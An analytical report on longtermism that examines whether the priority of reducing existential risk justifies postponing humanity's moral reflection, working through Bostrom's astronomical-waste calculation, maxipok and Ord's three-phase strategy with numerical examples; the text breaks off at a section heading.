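# Astronomical stakes and the postponement of moral reflection

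## The argument for putting reflection off, and the terms it uses

Longtermism is the view that the effects of present decisions on the far future matter greatly, and in its stronger versions that they matter more than anything else about those decisions. Some longtermists have proposed that civilisation should first make itself safe from disasters that would end it or ruin it for good, and only then work out what to do with the future it has secured. The philosopher Toby Ord set out this order in *The Precipice* (2020), as the first two phases of a three-phase strategy.

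The usual reason for putting safety first is the size of the stakes. If humanity's future could be enormously long and populous, then even a very small improvement in the odds of having that future seems to outweigh whatever humanity would gain by starting to reflect a little sooner. But this reasoning doesn't depend on the date, so someone could repeat it every century and each time conclude that humanity should do more safety work and leave reflection for later. This report calls the full line of reasoning the deferral argument. Whether it recommends waiting forever depends on assumptions about risk, value and effort that are easy to leave unstated.

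### The basic terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. A world dictatorship that no later generation could overthrow would count, even if nobody died when it was founded. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe, but the term is also commonly used for a particular threat that could cause one. Ord estimates the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, and engineered pandemics are one of the existential risks included in that total.

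In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a 2020 podcast interview, Ord considered a civilisation that continues down a bad path for millions of years, always able to turn back but never doing so. He calls this a failure to achieve humanity's potential rather than an existential catastrophe, because nothing destroys that potential at any moment. A humanity that stayed safe but put off its moral thinking for ever would seem to belong in the same category, so a policy of minimising existential risk, in Ord's sense, would not count endless postponement as a loss. Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) uses a looser definition, which covers anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth, and might be broad enough to include endless postponement.

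Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of saving a thousand lives has an expected value of ten lives, the same as saving ten people for certain.

Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb for people who want to do good impartially, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without existential catastrophe. A philanthropist who follows it would fund work that slightly lowers the chance of a species-ending pandemic over moral philosophy that would somewhat improve the futures in which humanity survives. How strictly to take the rule is disputed. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a 2026 forum post by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, objected that a heuristic cannot be true or false, only more or less reliable than its rivals, and pointed out that Bostrom offered maxipok as "a rule of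 thumb or a prima facie suggestion". This matters for the deferral argument because postponing reflection endlessly requires a rule that always holds, and a rule of thumb can work well for a century and then stop working.

Existential security is Ord's term for a state in which existential risk is low and stays low, so that total risk over all future time is small. A civilisation that held its risk steady at one per cent per century would not qualify, since it would last only about a hundred centuries on average.

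The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity works out what is valuable before making large-scale, irreversible choices. MacAskill, a philosopher who did much to spread the idea, pictured ten billion people debating for ten thousand years without settling the stars, in an interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). *Long reflection*, an encyclopedic entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists proposed lengths of "centuries (or more)" from Ord, tens of thousands of years from a research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, and perhaps a million years from MacAskill.

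"Starting reflection" can therefore mean either that the whole of civilisation enters the long reflection or that some people now do serious work on the questions it would address. It is much easier to argue for postponing the first than the second, and the word "reflection" alone does not make clear which is being postponed.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in order, the deferral argument runs as follows.

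1. If humanity avoids existential catastrophe, its future may be vast, and so may the value in it.
2. Even a small cut in existential risk secures, in expectation, a small share of that value, and a small share of something vast is still very large.
3. Starting to reflect now rather than later gains only a little.
4. So the next unit of effort should go to reducing existential risk, and reflection should wait.
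5. The same comparison holds at every later date.

These premises come from different authors, writing for different purposes. Premises 1 and 2 come from Bostrom. *Astronomical Waste* compares two goals a utilitarian might pursue: making humanity spread through space sooner, and making it more likely that humanity ever does. Bostrom finds that reducing the risk of failure by one percentage point outweighs a delay of more than ten million years. This comparison does not concern moral reflection, and applying it there requires the further assumption that postponing reflection, like postponing technology, only delays the start of a good future. If early reflection changes what sort of future humanity gets, Bostrom's comparison does not cover the case.

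Premise 3 has two main sources. One is Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), whose last chapter treats an intellectual discovery as making information arrive sooner. According to *Superintelligence 29*, an online reading group's summary of that chapter, Bostrom thought that for many questions in mathematics and philosophy an earlier answer matters little, and that later people or machines will probably be better placed to find it. But an answer to a question about AI safety is useless if it comes too late, so he concluded that researchers should favour the problems with deadlines.

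MacAskill is the other source, though a less straightforward one. In a 2018 interview that MichaelA quotes, he said that the thing to do with the deep question of where societies ought to be going is to "punt it", and that even a million years is very little time on a cosmic scale. But he meant a million years of reflection. He was arguing that humanity can think at length before it settles the universe, because little is lost by waiting. The deferral argument uses the same premise to justify more safety work before any reflection starts. MacAskill's remark doesn't rule that out, but he plainly did not intend it.

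Ord comes closest to stating premise 4. He allows that starting to reflect now would do no harm, but ranks it below getting to safety, and ends the passage with "This is the task of our time. The rest can wait." The review of *The Precipice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* quotes these lines and objects that humanity needs some philosophy to decide which risks to reduce. For example, the procreation asymmetry is the view that it is bad to create miserable lives but not good to create happy ones. On that view a peaceful extinction might be no great loss, while a permanent dystopia would be terrible, so anyone who held it would work on different dangers from someone who thought happy future lives valuable in themselves. The review also notes that greater scepticism about unprecedented events could lower the estimate of risk this century from Ord's one in six to one in a thousand. When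 answering an ethical or epistemological question would redirect safety work in this way, reflection does not compete with safety for effort. The objection seems right, but it only supports reflecting now on questions that bear on safety work, and not on a question such as what the best future would look like in a billion years.

None of these authors asserts premise 5. Ord and MacAskill both expect reflection to begin once humanity is secure, and Ord's reason for putting safety first is specific to the present. He told 80,000 Hours that other work can happen later, but "this is the only time you can work on securing the future". The complete argument is therefore a composite, and refuting it would not refute Bostrom, MacAskill or Ord.

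The fifth premise is still natural to add, because the reasoning does not obviously stop once humanity reaches existential security. Suppose humanity has reduced its total remaining risk to one in a thousand, another century of work would halve that, and the future would otherwise last a billion years, with every year equally valuable. Halving the risk is then worth 500,000 years of that future, while waiting a century gives up a hundred years. By the standard that put safety first at the outset, safety should still come first. Someone who wants reflection to begin at the point Ord and MacAskill have in mind needs a reason why the comparison comes out differently there.

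### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

People who worry about the deferral argument may have any of three conclusions in mind, and these would need very different support.

In the most extreme case, reflection never starts. Anyone who accepts and follows the advice at every date waits forever. This requires premise 5 at full strength, with no last date at which the comparison still favours delay. Never reflecting also undercuts the reason for caring about safety, at least for those who valued the long future because of what humanity might choose to do with it.

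A much weaker conclusion is that reflection starts only after thousands of years, when the gains from safety work finally fall below the losses from waiting. Anyone who agrees with MacAskill that a million years is short compared with the future at stake can't reject this conclusion merely because the wait is long, though it may sound absurd. The conclusion is also easy to confuse with the standard proposal, in which people spend the thousands of years reflecting, after a wait of no fixed length.

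The remaining conclusion is that reflection is never the top priority at the margin, meaning that the next unit of money or attention always does more good elsewhere. This can be true even while people do a good deal of reflection. Ord observed in the same interview that moral philosophers and public intellectuals are already discussing what an ideal future might be, and many of them would have little to offer a programme on asteroids or pathogens. For reflection never to start as a result, a single agent would have to control all the resources and send each unit wherever it does the most good. Humanity is not such an agent, although a philanthropic foundation might come close with its own budget.

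In *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?*, Arel (2025) used numerical estimates to compare additional work on reflection with additional work on preventing extinction. AI safety stood in for the latter because Arel takes AI to be the leading extinction risk. The essay is a draft for reviewers, and Arel does not yet endorse its conclusions. Its most useful part is a break-even case in which humanity has a 44% chance of securing itself against extinction and, if it does, a 33% chance of reflecting well. Reflecting well makes the future ten times as valuable. If a surviving future without good reflection has a value of 1, the average surviving future has a value of about 4, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds about 0.04 in expected value. Raising the chance of good reflection by one percentage point also adds about 0.04, because good reflection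 adds 9 in value but only in the 44% of cases where humanity survives. The two kinds of work are therefore about equally valuable if a unit of effort raises both probabilities by the same amount.

Raising the value of good reflection without limit would put it ahead by only a third, since humanity has to survive in order to reflect, and survival becomes more valuable too. It matters more for the deferral argument that the size of the future cancels out, because a future a million times larger makes both sides of the comparison a million times larger. Premises 1 and 2 then give no reason to favour safety over reflection, and the choice depends on how much the next unit of effort changes each probability. Arel thinks reflection may be about five times better by that measure, mainly because so few people work on it (100 or fewer, by a very rough estimate, against 1,200 in AI safety). The factor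 of five deserves little weight, given where it comes from. The size of the future cancels out whatever that factor is, but only if reflection makes a lasting difference to the value of the future, which premise 3 in effect denies.

### Three questions to ask of any case

Calculations, thought experiments and formal models of postponement all give answers that depend largely on assumptions about three things.

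In the billion-year example, waiting lost only a hundred years of value, but delay could do more harm in at least two ways. Each century of waiting may bring its own chance of catastrophe, usually called background risk, which threatens the future that waiting was supposed to protect. The opportunity to reflect may also end through lock-in, which is entry into a state of values, institutions or power that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. If lock-in comes before reflection, there is no later date to defer to. Lukas Gloor made a version of this point in an essay on suffering-focused ethics that MichaelA also quotes. Gloor argued that leaving moral philosophy to later generations works well if thoughtful and well-meaning people end up in charge, but that those futures least need help. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from cases in which events pass a point of no return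 before such people gain control.

If every civilisation that survives ends up in roughly the same good state, reflection affects only how soon it gets there, and premise 3 is safe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a long critique of maxipok, argues instead that widespread moral reflection before any lock-in is one way to make the future permanently better without changing the chance of catastrophe, since people who have thought harder are more likely to find and adopt good values. If that is right, waiting lowers the chance of a much better future, and this loss grows with the future's size just as the gain from safety does. If reflection that starts late can still have this effect, however, most of the loss disappears and the case for waiting recovers.

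The returns to further safety work probably shrink over time, because humanity deals with the easiest and most obvious dangers first. But waiting remains the better choice until those returns fall below what delay loses, and when the future is very large and delay loses almost nothing, that threshold is extremely low. With a billion years at stake and no background risk, another century of safety work beats starting at once as long as it cuts total risk by more than one part in ten million. Background risk raises the threshold sharply. If each century of waiting carries a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe that starting now would avoid, a century's work has to remove more than that much risk from the rest of the future to justify the wait.

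## Bostrom's 2003 calculation: one percentage point of risk against ten million years

The threshold of one part in ten million for a century of waiting comes from *Astronomical Waste*. Stars are already shining on empty space, and Bostrom begins by asking how many worthwhile lives their energy could have supported before we settle it, and whether a utilitarian should therefore hurry.

### From stars to lives

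The estimate covers only the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which Bostrom takes to contain about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. An advanced civilisation might use the energy of each star to run a planet-sized computer. On one estimate that Bostrom cites, such a computer could perform 10⁴² operations per second. He puts the human brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer. The rest is simple arithmetic:

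- 10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second per star = 10⁵⁵ operations per second
- 10⁵⁵ operations per second ÷ 10¹⁷ per brain = 10³⁸ simulated minds running at once

If a life lasts about a century, every century of delay loses about 10³⁸ lives. Bostrom also gives the loss as 10²⁹ lives per second. A century has about three billion seconds, so 3 × 10²⁸ would be closer, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.

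Readers who doubt that a computer could house a person can use Bostrom's biological lower bound instead. He supposes that an average star could support 10¹⁰ (ten billion) ordinary humans, which gives 10²³ people across the supercluster and a loss of more than ten trillion lives per second. He also mentions a much higher figure, at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century, which Milan Ćirković derived from the rate at which entropy increases. Bostrom does not rely on it because it assumes that a civilisation could use all of the lost entropy, and no known technology comes close to doing so.

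The simulated and biological estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, but Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge. The comparison he goes on to make would hold even if they weren't.

### Why safety beats speed

Bostrom rejects the conclusion that speeding up technology, even by a moment, does the most good, although the figure of ten trillion lives lost per second of delay seems to support it. Humanity might never settle space, and it would then lose its whole future rather than just the first few years. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas the delays people can realistically affect last for years or decades. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of over ten million years.

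Bostrom doesn't show the working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that the settled future would last T years and be worth v per year, and that humanity has a probability P of reaching it. The expected value of the future is P × v × T. If the end date is fixed, a delay of d years removes P × v × d. Raising the probability of success by a small amount Δ adds Δ × v × T. The two are equal when

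d = (Δ ÷ P) × T.

If a billion years are at stake, the gain is 0.01 and P is close to 1, then d is ten million years. d is larger if the future lasts several billion years or if P is well below 1.

The value per year, v, which included all the stars, computers and brains, has dropped out. The comparison therefore depends on how long the future lasts and very little on how many people live in it. A supercluster with 10²³ people gives the same answer as one with 10³⁸ simulated minds.

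The formula implies that a one-in-a-billion cut in existential risk makes up for about one year of delay. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord derives a more general version, in which a year's delay matters as much as a change in the chance of survival equal to one year divided by humanity's whole lifespan. If humanity lasts only a million years, as a typical species does, a cut of about one in a million makes up for a year's delay, and a cut of one percentage point makes up for only ten thousand years.

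An estimate in *The Precipice* provides a separate rough check on Bostrom's figure. Ord estimates that, as the universe expands, about one five-billionth of the galaxies we can still reach move permanently out of reach each year. At that rate, one percentage point of risk is equivalent to a delay of about fifty million years.

Bostrom writes, correctly, that the loss from delay would remain enormous even with some discounting of future goods, but the length of delay that a given reduction in risk justifies is much more sensitive to discounting. Someone who discounts value by 1% per year loses about 1% of the future's present value with each year of delay, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about one year instead of ten million. Even a discount rate of one in a million per year lowers the figure to ten thousand years. Ord uses no discounting of this kind and describes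 its rejection as the consensus among moral philosophers, and the deferral argument depends on that consensus being right.

Later writers have mostly kept the concern about risk and forgotten that the paper's title refers to delay. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the phrase, people who cite "astronomical waste" typically mean the loss from failing to expand, which some call "astronomical stakes".

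### Treating reflection as a delay

The exchange rate applies to reflection only if postponing reflection does no harm beyond the delay. Humanity would have to reflect equally well and reach equally good conclusions whenever it began, and then settle space.

A distinction that Beckstead (2013) draws in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* helps in judging that assumption. He separates speeding up development from changing the world's trajectory, the course its development follows. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so a little later, so Edison mostly brought the invention forward. The US Constitution, by contrast, came from deliberation among a particular group of men, could easily have been different, and has been hard to change since. Bostrom's argument shows that reducing risk matters more than speeding up development,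 but as Beckstead points out, it doesn't show that reducing risk matters more than other lasting changes of trajectory.

The exchange rate therefore applies if moral reflection is like the light bulb. Beckstead also suggests how it might differ. Later generations can usually fix the problems they inherit, but if their values have changed, they may not agree that these are problems. People who inherited bad values might never start the reflection that their ancestors had left for them.

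In that case the loss could be far larger than the exchange rate implies. On Ord's figures, raising humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 81% increases the expected value of the future by 1.25%, as does making the whole future 1.25% better. By the same reasoning, if early reflection would make the whole future even one part in a million better, and late reflection would not, missing the early reflection is as bad as a thousand years of delay. Ord warns that most supposedly permanent improvements would have happened eventually anyway. He considers locked-in values the most plausible exception.

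### How long the wait would last

The light-bulb assumption is the one most favourable to postponement. The next two examples, which are this report's own, show how much postponement it supports. In both, the remaining risk is the total probability that an existential catastrophe ever happens if humanity stops its extra safety work now and begins to reflect. This risk starts at 10%, and nothing goes wrong during the wait. Under these assumptions, humanity should wait another year whenever a year's work would cut the remaining risk by more than one in a billion.

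Suppose the remaining risk halves every century. The first century of work removes five percentage points, enough to justify fifty million years of delay, so waiting is clearly right. After 1,800 years the remaining risk is about one in 2.6 million. Halving it again removes about 1.9 in ten million, still more than the one in ten million needed to justify another century of delay. The next halving removes only 0.95 in ten million, so waiting is no longer worthwhile after about 1,900 years.

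Now suppose that the dangers grow harder to deal with at a faster rate, so that the remaining risk after t years is 10% ÷ (1 + t/100). The risk again falls to 5% in the first century, but it is 3.3% after two centuries and still 0.5% after 1,900 years. Each year's work cuts the risk by 0.001 ÷ (1 + t/100)². The yearly cut falls to one in a billion when 1 + t/100 equals 1,000, after about 100,000 years, when the remaining risk is one in ten thousand.

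People living at the end of the first century would see almost the same record in either case, with risk halved and more work to do. Yet the right length of the wait would differ by a factor of about fifty, depending on how the returns to safety work declined later. It seems unlikely that anyone could estimate this in advance, and the sensible policy in both cases would be to carry on and reassess.

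The waits also depend on what a year of delay costs. The table repeats both calculations at other prices.

| Cost of waiting one more year | Risk halves every century | Risk falls as 10% ÷ (1 + t/100) |
|---|---|---|
| One in five billion | about 2,200 years | about 220,000 years |
| One in a billion | about 1,900 years | about 100,000 years |
| One in a million | about 940 years | about 3,100 years |
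| One in 100,000 | about 610 years | about 900 years |

The bottom row corresponds to a background risk of one in a thousand per century that starting now would avoid. That risk is small by most standards, but the expected loss from it is ten thousand times the loss from the delay itself, and it reduces a wait of 100,000 years to 900. When risk falls quickly, the wait depends little on the length of the future. Making the future ten times longer adds about 330 years in the halving case but roughly triples the wait in the slower case.

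### What would make the wait endless

Neither wait is endless, and no other pattern of declining risk would make it so if each year of waiting must reduce the risk by at least one in a billion. Humanity starts with ten percentage points of risk to remove, so the reductions can continue for at most 100 million years. That is an extremely long time, but it is finite, so there is a last date at which the comparison still favours delay. This refutes the fifth premise of the deferral argument on the assumptions most favourable to waiting.

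Taking Bostrom's wording literally is one way to remove the limit. He writes that if our actions have "even the slightest effect on the probability of eventual colonization", this will outweigh their effect on its timing. If that were true without exception, a cut in risk of one in a trillion would justify another century of waiting, and so would every smaller cut after it. His own figure of ten million years per percentage point implies otherwise, because at that rate a century's delay requires a cut in risk of at least one in ten million. His sentence is reasonable for the delays of years or decades that he had in mind, but it would be a mistake to apply it to waits of any length.

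Bostrom defines safety as the probability that humanity eventually settles space. If settlement has to wait for reflection, and reflection never begins, that probability is zero. Postponing reflection forever therefore also fails by the standard used to justify postponement.

The wait could also become endless if delay lost nothing of value. This would happen if the future were infinitely long, since a century would be no share of the whole, or if humanity's end moved back a year for every year of delay. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), contrasts an end date fixed by an outside event, such as the sun burning out, with one that depends on humanity's own development, such as the invention of a technology that soon destroys its inventors. If the end date is fixed, advancing all progress by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final,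 perhaps much higher, quality. If the end also comes a year sooner, humanity only loses a year at today's quality, which Ord compares to skipping a good early track on an album. Delaying progress would then add a year at today's quality and take nothing from later, so any reduction in risk, however small, would justify waiting another year.

This argument for endless waiting works only if delay is nearly certain to postpone the end date too. Ord calculates that if the final years are ten times as good as present ones, a 10% chance of a fixed end is enough to make advancing progress worthwhile in expectation. The same chance makes delay harmful in expectation, and a lower one would do so if the final years were better still. At 10%, with a future vastly better than the present, each year of waiting loses about one ten-billionth of the future's expected value. The waits in the two examples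 lengthen to about 2,300 and 320,000 years but remain finite. Since stars burn out, it is hard to see how the chance of a fixed end could be zero.

More realistically, new technologies might keep creating dangers as fast as safety work removed them. Safety work might then go on removing more than a one-in-a-billion risk every year. But nobody could then finish making humanity safe, so postponing reflection until the work was done would make little sense. It would be more natural for some people to work on safety permanently while others reflected.

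### The cost of a long reflection

By the same calculation, once humanity starts to reflect, it loses little by taking a long time. Ten thousand years of reflection before settling space would use up one part in 100,000 of a billion-year future, a loss equivalent to a thousandth of a percentage point of existential risk. MacAskill's million years would use up one part in a thousand, so they would be worthwhile if they made the resulting future more than 0.1% better than a hasty choice would have.

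So anyone who defends waiting thousands of years for the sake of safety can't also object that the long reflection would take too long.

Background risk also changes the comparison. At one in a thousand per century, ten thousand years of reflection carries a total risk of about 9.5%, which is thousands of times worse than the lost time. Unless reflection itself lowers that risk, only a civilisation that is already very safe can reflect for that long with little expected loss. This is a good reason to do a lot of safety work first, but once the background risk is that low, further safety work adds little to the case for waiting.

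### The 2013 paper and the value of not yet knowing

In 2003 Bostrom told standard utilitarians that their first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk. He is more cautious in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), where he states maxipok. In the passage that Beckstead quotes, reducing existential risks should be "a dominant consideration" for anyone acting from impersonal concern for humankind, and maxipok is only a rule of thumb. *Beyond Existential Risk* paraphrases this as "the dominant consideration", which is slightly stronger. A dominant consideration can leave room for others, for example when the remaining risk is one in ten million and a century of further work would halve it.

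In the 2013 paper, Bostrom also makes a well-known claim about tiny reductions in existential risk. He deliberately assumes a modest future in which a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. If each person lives a century, that is 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in a hundred million, would then save 100 million lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as saving a million people. He makes the same point about a cut of one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point, using a much larger estimate of 10⁵² lives.

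Some philosophers doubt that anyone should act on probabilities this small. Even if they are wrong, Bostrom's claim supports much less waiting than it seems to. He compares a cut in risk with ordinary good deeds, whose value does not grow with the length of the future, but the loss from delay depends on how good the future is. In the same billion-year future, a cut of one millionth of a percentage point is worth ten years of delay, because ten years of life for a billion people also adds up to 100 million lives. Someone who waited a century for that cut would lose ten times what they gained.

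Bostrom also writes that our present understanding of value may be confused, and that we may not even be able to imagine the best outcomes. He concludes that it is very valuable to keep options open by preserving, and ideally improving, humanity's ability to recognise what is good and steer towards it. Humanity keeps those options by preventing existential catastrophe.

This is perhaps the best reason for putting safety before reflection, since it doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the future should contain. But an option has value only if someone might use it. Improving the ability to recognise value also seems much like starting to reflect, or at least preparing to, so Bostrom's reasoning gives some support to pursuing safety and reflection at the same time.

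Bostrom goes further in this direction in his reply to Beckstead, printed at the end of Beckstead's essay. He points out that getting permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state already counts as an existential catastrophe, so maxipok would recommend moral reflection if neglecting it made that outcome more likely. He accepts that the concept of existential risk is less useful if futures vary continuously in quality than if almost all of them are either very good or very bad. He also suggests, as a promising goal, a civilisation that people could trust to resolve uncertainty about values well, and to find acceptable compromises where it can't be resolved. A civilisation that had spent 100,000 years on safety alone might be extremely secure without being trustworthy in this way.

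### Why the person-affecting version is weaker

Bostrom's calculation assumes that it is good to create happy people who would not otherwise exist. In the last part of *Astronomical Waste*, he considers utilitarians who reject this assumption and hold a person-affecting view. They care about making people's lives better, but don't count the absence of possible people as a loss. For them, extinction is bad because of what it does to the people it kills.

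Bostrom first supposes that nobody alive in 2003 will live to benefit from space settlement. Sudden extinction would then take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive that year. Lowering its probability by one percentage point would be as good as saving 60 million of them. This is comparable with what someone might achieve against poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk becomes one very important aim among several. These people also could not gain anything from safety work that took a thousand years to produce benefits.

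The stakes rise again if some people now alive might survive to enjoy that future, for example because ageing can be halted. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below about 1%, and a 1% chance of living for perhaps billions of subjective years could still be worth an enormous amount. But speed matters to existing people as well as safety, because they would have to live until the benefits arrived. Bostrom later put the number of deaths at about 170,000 a day (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026), which is roughly 0.8% of the world's population each year. If those who died during a delay would otherwise have shared in the benefits, a year's delay does about as much harm as 0.8 percentage points of existential risk, so reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about fifteen months.

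## Ord's three phases, and proposals to start reflecting before the first is complete

Bostrom's exchange rate converts a cut in risk into a length of delay, but it doesn't cover what humanity should do once it is fairly safe. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes an order of work, which he calls a grand strategy for humanity. He puts safety before reflection, as in the deferral argument, but he expects the safety stage to end. Whether it could go on forever depends on what counts as finishing it and on how much reflection can happen during it.

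### Security, reflection and humanity's potential

Under Ord's strategy, humanity first reaches existential security. It then holds the long reflection, for as long as that takes, and only afterwards tries to achieve its potential, meaning the best futures realistically open to it.

Ord divides the security work into preserving humanity's potential and protecting it. Preserving it means getting through the dangers of the next few decades. In an April 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, for example, he called for the United States and Russia to renew New START, a nuclear arms treaty that was about to expire. Protecting it means building safeguards that will work against dangers nobody has thought of yet, such as institutions that investigate new risks and a public morality that takes the distant future seriously. Ord compares preserving to fighting the latest fire, and protecting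 to making sure fire never again poses a serious threat.

People can work on preserving and protecting at the same time, but only preserving has a natural end, because a particular crisis passes while an institution can always be improved. The worry about endless postponement therefore mostly concerns protection. Ord adds to it when he writes that existential security is ultimately about reducing total risk "by as many percentage points as possible". Taken literally, that aim has no end, because the risk can nearly always be reduced by some further fraction of a point. Yet he also warns that zero risk is an impossible target and that pursuing it may well be counter-productive. He proposes that humanity set a strict risk budget for its entire future and divide it carefully between generations, since no generation can replace what an earlier one has used.

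Minimising risk and keeping to a risk budget can lead to different choices. Suppose that ten thousand years of reflection would add a tenth of a percentage point to humanity's total risk. A civilisation that cared only about minimising risk would never begin, but one with a risk budget of 10%, and a tenth of a point to spare, could begin whenever it judged the reflection worth the danger. The budget fits the rest of Ord's strategy better, because he wants security for the sake of what humanity does afterwards.

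### Risks that shrink by a tenth each century

A steady risk of 1% per century would use up any budget in the end. Ord therefore works through an example in which the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The chance of surviving every century is

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.9046.

Humanity then has about a 90.5% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, however many centuries pass. This is possible because the risks from all centuries have a finite sum of 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.1, or 10%. The overall chance of catastrophe is slightly lower, about 9.5%, because the later risks only matter if humanity survives the earlier ones.

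Ord thinks a decline like this may be easier to achieve than it looks. A better understanding of risk, or a well-designed institution, keeps reducing risk in later centuries, so even a constant amount of effort could make each century safer than the last. Humanity may also run out of dangerous new technologies to invent.

After n centuries, the risks still to come add up to about 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ.

| Centuries survived | Risk in the next century | Total risk still to come |
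|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | about 10% |
| 10 | 0.35% | about 3.5% |
| 22 | 0.1% | about 1% |
| 44 | 0.01% | about 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.00003% | about 0.0003% |

The total risk never reaches zero, so humanity would wait forever if it required zero risk before reflecting. Nothing else in the series marks when the long reflection should begin, so someone would have to choose an acceptable limit to set the date. Humanity could begin at once with a limit of 10%, but it would have to wait about 2,200 years to reach 1%, and roughly another 2,200 for each further tenfold cut.

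Ord's own account of security suggests that humanity could reach it early. He says it is enough to set humanity firmly on a course where it takes new risks seriously and manages them from the start. A civilisation reliably on the path in the table would arguably meet this standard in its first century, with nearly all of the 10% still ahead of it. But it would be hard to know that it was on that path, because one century of falling risk looks much the same whether or not the fall will continue.

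Although the series falls smoothly, the path also gets harder to follow, because humanity would eventually have to protect itself from nature as well as from its own inventions. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that natural risks, mainly supervolcanoes, amount to about one in 10,000 over the next hundred years. The series drops below that level after about 4,400 years. If the natural risk stayed constant, humanity would last about a million years on average.

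### Whether waiting makes humanity safer

The total risk still to come in the table falls from 10% to 3.5% in the first thousand years largely because humanity has by then lived through the other 6.5 points, so the fall does not measure the benefit of postponing reflection. Measured from the beginning, the total is about 9.5% whether reflection starts in the first century or the forty-fourth. Waiting lowers that total only if reflection would interfere with the work that reduces the risk.

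Suppose reflection took up enough attention that risk shrank by 9% per century instead of 10%. Starting at once would then raise total risk from 9.5% to about 10.5%, and at Bostrom's exchange rate, humanity should certainly wait. But the harm from starting gets smaller as the remaining risk falls. After about 8,800 years, waiting another century would avoid less than one in ten million of extra risk, too little to justify the delay.

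Suppose instead that reflection makes people more careful, so that risk shrinks by 11% per century. Starting at once then lowers the total risk to about 8.7%, and there is no reason to wait. A modest change in reflection's effect on safety therefore moves the right starting date by thousands of years. Ord's series doesn't show which case is more realistic, and the effect seems hard to estimate with much confidence. But safety work and moral reflection don't need the same people, and Ord expects security to require greater wisdom, so there is no strong reason to presume that reflection would do harm.

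### How strictly Ord and MacAskill mean the order

MacAskill described a similar sequence two years before *The Precipice*. In the interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he said that the long reflection would begin once existential risk was "basically zero". By then people would also have far greater intelligence, better technology and a much better empirical understanding of the world. They would lock in as little as possible, committing only to things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as knowledge, empathy, cooperation and time to think.

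MacAskill added a stage in an interview from the same year, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, where he also spoke of "punting" the deep question. After cutting extinction risk to basically zero, humanity would start to develop a society that could reflect well and keep its options open. It might also deal with poverty and other particularly bad problems of the present along the way.

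If "basically zero" meant a total remaining risk of one in a million, a civilisation on Ord's series would need about 10,900 years to get there. But MacAskill's other remarks in the same interview count against such a strict reading. His interviewer asked whether he worried most about controlling AI systems, about coordinating and adding up people's preferences, or about moral philosophy. MacAskill chose moral philosophy by a wide margin, though he admitted that he was probably biased. He feared that people would assume values to be a matter of opinion and never ask where society ought to be heading. He also thought history was very unlikely to follow his orderly sequence, and said that the crucial thing was to make moral thinking more likely to be "at the table". So he wanted people to start taking the moral question seriously before the time came to answer it.

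Ord's position is similar. He accepts that early reflection would do no harm, and he told the Future of Life Institute that the point of looking ahead to the later phases is to see that humanity can set some things aside, such as discovering the nature of goodness, and for now only needs to avoid ending up in one of the worst worlds. But in the same answer he counted changes to common-sense morality as part of the work of reaching security. *The Precipice* also suggests encouraging a culture of rigorous and rational debate now, because true ideas spread better in such a culture. Some moral thinking therefore belongs to the security phase itself.

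Ord told 80,000 Hours that he based the order on imagining humanity as a single agent that could coordinate its actions. Such an agent would put out the fires, install alarms and sprinklers, work out how best to use its resources, and then use them. He called this simple means-ends reasoning and said people should not always adopt this perspective. Often they should ask what they can change at the margin, or how disagreements between people affect the situation. Someone deciding whether to fund a moral philosopher or a biosecurity laboratory is asking a marginal question and can't answer it from the order of the phases.

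In that interview, Ord also made a point that supports early reflection, though he did not present it that way. He said that people are not yet fighting fiercely over what the ideal future would be, but might once they realise they could bring one about, so they can discuss it more carefully now. If he is right, people who wait for security may have better tools for the discussion but find it harder to hold calmly.

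Ord's best argument for putting safety first is that survival helps with almost any goal that reflection might later recommend. Some philosophers have wondered, for instance, whether it is possible to create infinite value. Ord replies that if it is, a humanity that survives the present will have a huge amount of time to work out how. The argument is unusually robust because it doesn't depend on knowing the right goal, but it does assume that the measures humanity takes to survive will leave its later choices open.

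These remarks suggest that Ord means the order of the phases to be strict for irreversible action but looser for thought. Humanity shouldn't settle the universe before it has reflected, or relax about existential risk in order to reflect. But nothing he says requires moral philosophers to wait until the risk falls below some figure. He also doesn't expect the security phase to last indefinitely. He told 80,000 Hours that the present dangerous period could only last a handful of centuries, since humanity will either reduce the risk or succumb to it. This claim is a version of the time of perils hypothesis and the closest he comes to giving a date.

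### Security measures that lock in values

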